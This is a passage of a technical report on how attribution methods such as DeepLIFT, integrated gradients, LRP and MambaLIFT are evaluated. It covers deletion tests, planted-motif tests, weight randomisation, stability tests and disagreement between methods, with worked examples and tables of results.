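Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network, so most tests check something that good attributions should make possible, such as finding the pixels that affect the output most. Judging heatmaps by eye is unreliable because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people favour maps that match their own expectations, even when a different map is closer to what the network does.

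### What the tests can measure

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and measures how far the output falls. It works with any network, but removed pixels have to be replaced with another value, such as grey. The network may never have been trained on photographs with grey patches, so its output for them may be unreliable.

The test also uses only the order of the scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives the inputs scores of 0 and 1, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output to 0, so both sets of scores get the same result, as would scores of 1 and 0, which no method in this report produces.

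Hooker and colleagues avoid the unfamiliar images by removing the highest-scoring pixels from the training data and training a new network on what is left. But if two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the new network can use the other and lose no accuracy. In this test, integrated gradients did worse than random scores.

Researchers can also plant a known pattern in artificial data and check whether it receives high scores. They then know what distinguishes the classes, but the network may have learned to use something else, as Han and Kim's network did with the TBP sites. In that case, the method would fail a simple test even if its scores correctly showed what the network used.

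Researchers can replace the trained weights with random numbers and check whether the heatmap changes. If it stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned. A change is much weaker evidence that the heatmap does explain this, since even a meaningless formula passes the test if it depends on the weights.

### Digits and DNA

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper used both deletion tests and tests with planted patterns. For the deletion test, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten test digits, then tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. Then they erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the 784 in the image, and measured how far the network's output shifted from the original digit towards the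 target.

Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule produced the largest shifts, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule did worse. Integrated gradients did only about as well as gradient×input, with either five or ten steps. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and threshold problems were probably uncommon in this network. If so, comparing with a reference had little to correct, and RevealCancel's advantage came from treating positive and negative contributions separately.

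For the other test, Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies each of two motifs, GATA1 and TAL1, into random 200-letter sequences. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained the network to predict whether each sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both. They then took the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and compared the strength of each match with its total score.

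In this test, gradient×input overrated weak matches because of the jumps in its scores described in the first section. One such match was CAGTTG, which resembles TAL1's CAGATG only by chance. The scores of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually.

Some methods that use a reference still made errors. When the task was to detect whether both motifs were present, gradient×input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. This task resembles taking the minimum of two numbers, because the output should be high only when both motifs are present, and these three methods also give all the credit for a minimum to one input. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected the error.

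These results come from one small network trained on artificial data, in tests designed by the method's developers. In a larger 2022 benchmark, also on artificial DNA, Prakash and colleagues found that the choice of reference mattered more than the choice between these rules.

### Removing many features at once

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that also used the size of the scores. A method satisfies their property, Sensitivity-n, if the scores of every set of n features add up to the drop in the output when those features are set to zero. With a zero reference, completeness is the special case in which n is the total number of features.

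For the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), no scores can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, so their scores must sum to 1, but removing either input alone changes nothing, so each score must be 0. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give each input 0.5, which satisfies the property for n = 2 but not for n = 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly.

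Researchers measured how closely each method's scores matched the features' effect on the output. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the fall in the output when those features were removed. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset, using networks for handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

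DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed closely on every network except the LSTM, where this version of DeepLIFT counts products twice. For most purposes, DeepLIFT's single backward pass was therefore a good substitute for the many gradients that integrated gradients computes. Removing one feature at a time scored best for small sets of features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for larger sets.

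The results depended heavily on the model, and differed greatly between two of the networks. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods did almost perfectly, because each word's contribution barely depended on the other words. On Inception V3, a much more complex image classifier, all the gradient-based methods often got the signs of the contributions wrong.

Even for a single image, the better method can depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten 0, following the rankings of two methods. The ranking based on removing each pixel individually lowered the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and integrated gradients lowered it faster after that. A paper that reported only the first 10 pixels would therefore have favored a different method from one that reported only the first 100.

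### Randomising the weights

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested a wide range of methods that, like DeepLIFT, change the backward pass. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working towards the first, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one.

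Of the methods that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed the randomisation test. The methods that failed included Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the last layers, which determine the predicted class. One popular LRP rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on a photograph of both animals.

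This LRP rule passes back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units. The first unit sends 0.7 of its score to the first unit in the layer below and 0.3 to the second, while the second unit sends 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The table shows how the scores change from two opposite starting points, which could stand for two classes.

| Layers passed | All the score on the first unit | All the score on the second unit |
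|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer mixes the scores using only non-negative numbers, so the two results converge. After five layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, long products of non-negative matrices behave this way. Products of larger matrices can also converge quickly. In a six-layer network, two random starting points produced almost exactly the same pattern.

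(Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, because discarding gradients makes its backward pass nonlinear.)

DeepLIFT avoids the convergence because negative weights turn positive multipliers negative, which allows multipliers from different paths to cancel. To check this explanation, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT in which positive and negative scores never influenced each other, and its scores converged like those of the methods that failed.

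The gradient also keeps its negative values, so gradient×input and integrated gradients don't have this problem either. The test gives a reason to prefer DeepLIFT to many other backward rules, but not to the gradient methods.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failure went unnoticed partly because pictures in the standard image datasets usually show only one kind of object. A map that highlights that object looks right for whichever class the user asks about.

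### Pixel replacement in a newer image network

More recently, Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT on VMamba using the pixel-replacement test from the section on references, replacing a tenth of the image at a time. A method's result is the average gap between the logits when the lowest-scoring pixels are replaced first and when the highest-scoring ones are, so random scores should give about 0. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs that were not used to choose the settings.

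| Method | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Gradient×input was barely better than chance. On the smaller network, it ordered the pixels usefully (a gap above zero) for only 51% of the images. But using a reference did not guarantee a good result, and some methods did well without one. SmoothGrad, which has no reference, beat integrated gradients with a mean-colour reference, and MambaLRP, which also has none, came close to MambaLIFT.

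Most of MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients comes from its rule for convolutional layers, which isn't part of DeepLIFT. Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT with and without this rule on the separate set of images they used to choose the settings. With the same four noise references, integrated gradients scored 2.52, MambaLIFT without the rule scored 2.79, and MambaLIFT with it scored 4.10, so the rule accounts for 1.31 of the 1.58 lead. A similar rule raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85.

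MambaLIFT far outperformed integrated gradients with a mean-colour reference, even without the extra rule. The advantage of the DeepLIFT-style backward pass thus shrank from large to small when a better reference replaced a poor one.

The test's pixel ranking may also favour the extra rule. Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so strong evidence against the class counts as highly relevant. Suppose a linear model takes three pixels as input, which contribute 5, −4 and 1 to the logit, and replacing a pixel removes its contribution. The table compares the correct scores with scores that wrongly ignore the negative pixel.

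| Scores | Logit, highest-scoring pixels first | Logit, lowest-scoring pixels first | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −4, 1 | 2, −3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 5, 0 | 2 |
| 5, 0, 1 | 2, −3, −4, 0 | 2, 6, 5, 0 | 4.5 |

The wrong scores do better, which may partly explain the extra rule's success, since that rule gives less weight to contributions that oppose a unit's change.

The results also depend on what replaces the pixels. When Kakati and Puhan used a blurred copy of the photograph instead of the mean colour, MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly disappeared, and on the larger network it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. MambaLIFT still led integrated gradients with noise references by roughly 1.3 on the smaller network and 1.0 on the larger one.

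### Networks with attention

DeepLIFT has done less well on networks with attention layers, in Edin and colleagues' tests on language models and in Fan and colleagues' tests with hospital records. Fan and colleagues' networks predicted a patient's death, length of stay or risk of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A method scores well on their measure if removing the features it ranks as important changes the prediction a lot and removing those it ranks as unimportant changes it little.

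Integrated gradients beat DeepLIFT in eight of the nine combinations of network and task, and Kernel SHAP beat DeepLIFT in six. In the networks with attention, a method that weights the attention maps by their gradients beat integrated gradients in four of six cases and DeepLIFT in five. It also ran about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients.

These counts don't show how large the differences were. One of the networks was also poor at predicting length of stay, with 24% of its predictions correct, compared with about 58% for the others. DeepLIFT's poor results may not apply to every implementation. Fan and colleagues suspect that attention self-repair caused them, but a program without proper rules for the multiplications and softmax in attention would also give poor scores. Kakati and Puhan's results on VMamba show that a DeepLIFT-style method can do well on a network with many multiplications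 if every operation has a rule.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used a very different test for translation models, based on the idea that a good explanation of a model should help another model imitate it. They computed how much each word of a sentence contributed to each word of its translation, then fed these scores into the attention layers of an untrained student network. If the scores captured something useful, the student should learn to translate better.

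The table gives BLEU scores for the student's translations into English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In these experiments, the student multiplied its own attention scores by the maps, which worked best overall.

| Source of the map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Gradient×input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
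| Gradient | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |

DeepLIFT was no more useful than the plain gradient for French and Arabic, and only slightly more useful for German. GradientSHAP came last in all three languages, possibly because random sampling made its maps noisier.

However, the test discards much of what distinguishes these methods. A translation model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues combined the scores for those numbers into one positive number per word, then rescaled it. This removes the signs and breaks completeness. Attention weights may also have had an unfair advantage, since the student used the maps inside its own attention layers. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps, it was most accurate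 on those that helped the student most. A map may therefore have scored well because a transformer could use it easily, whether or not it described the original model accurately.

The large gains also don't mean that attributions would improve a real translation system. The maps depended on the finished translation, so they gave the student information about the answer.

### Stability under small changes

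Another test is whether the scores stay the same when nothing important has changed. Sengupta and colleagues measured how much explanations drifted after small changes to the input, the features or the model, using brain recordings, measurements of human movement and data on electricity demand in Norway. A drift of 0 means the explanation didn't change.

| Change and data | Integrated gradients | Deep SHAP | DeepLIFT |
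|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input, brain recordings | 0.997 | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| Noise in the input, movement | 0.997 | 0.755 | 0.994 |
| Noise in the input, electricity | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| Different version of the model, brain recordings | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Different version of the model, electricity | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were almost equally unstable when noise was added to the input. Deep SHAP, which averaged over 100 references, was somewhat more stable. No method was consistently the most stable when the model changed from one version to another. The figures for model changes need caution because the study reports a drift of −0.29 for Deep SHAP on movement data, which is impossible under the study's own definition of drift.

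A stable explanation can still be wrong. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives every input the same scores never drifts. Their own method has zero drift by construction. On small photographs, integrated gradients was very stable under noise, but it mostly highlighted edges, and removing its highest-scoring pixels didn't lower the output steadily.

Their test with duplicated features can even penalise correct scores. Suppose a model computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₂ is a copy of x₁ and both are 1. With a zero reference, every complete and symmetric method gives each input 0.5. If the researchers merge the two features into one, that feature gets 1. The test counts the change from 0.5 for x₁ to 1 for the merged feature as drift, although both attributions are right.

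### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the methods' explanations of a prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the minimum of two numbers differently, and there are reasonable arguments for both answers. Methods with different references explain different changes in the output, so they needn't agree either. But some disagreements come from errors. When DeepLIFT's scores for a product add up to twice the output, they are wrong under any choice of axioms, and a completeness check reveals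 the error. Before comparing two methods, a user should therefore give them the same reference and the same output to explain, and check that each method's scores add up to the change in output.

Agreement between methods does not prove that their scores are correct, because many of the methods are closely related. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient×input, basic LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all give the same scores when the reference is zero, so getting the same heatmap from all four is no better evidence than getting it from one.

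If one method's ranking lowers the output faster in a deletion test, the pixels it ranks highest matter more to the network than the other method's, at least when they are removed together and replaced as in the test. The ranking is therefore useful for finding the part of an image to investigate. The test doesn't confirm the size of any score, since multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. MambaLIFT had the best deletion results in Kakati and Puhan's comparison, but it poorly predicted what happened when they reset the network's internal mechanisms.
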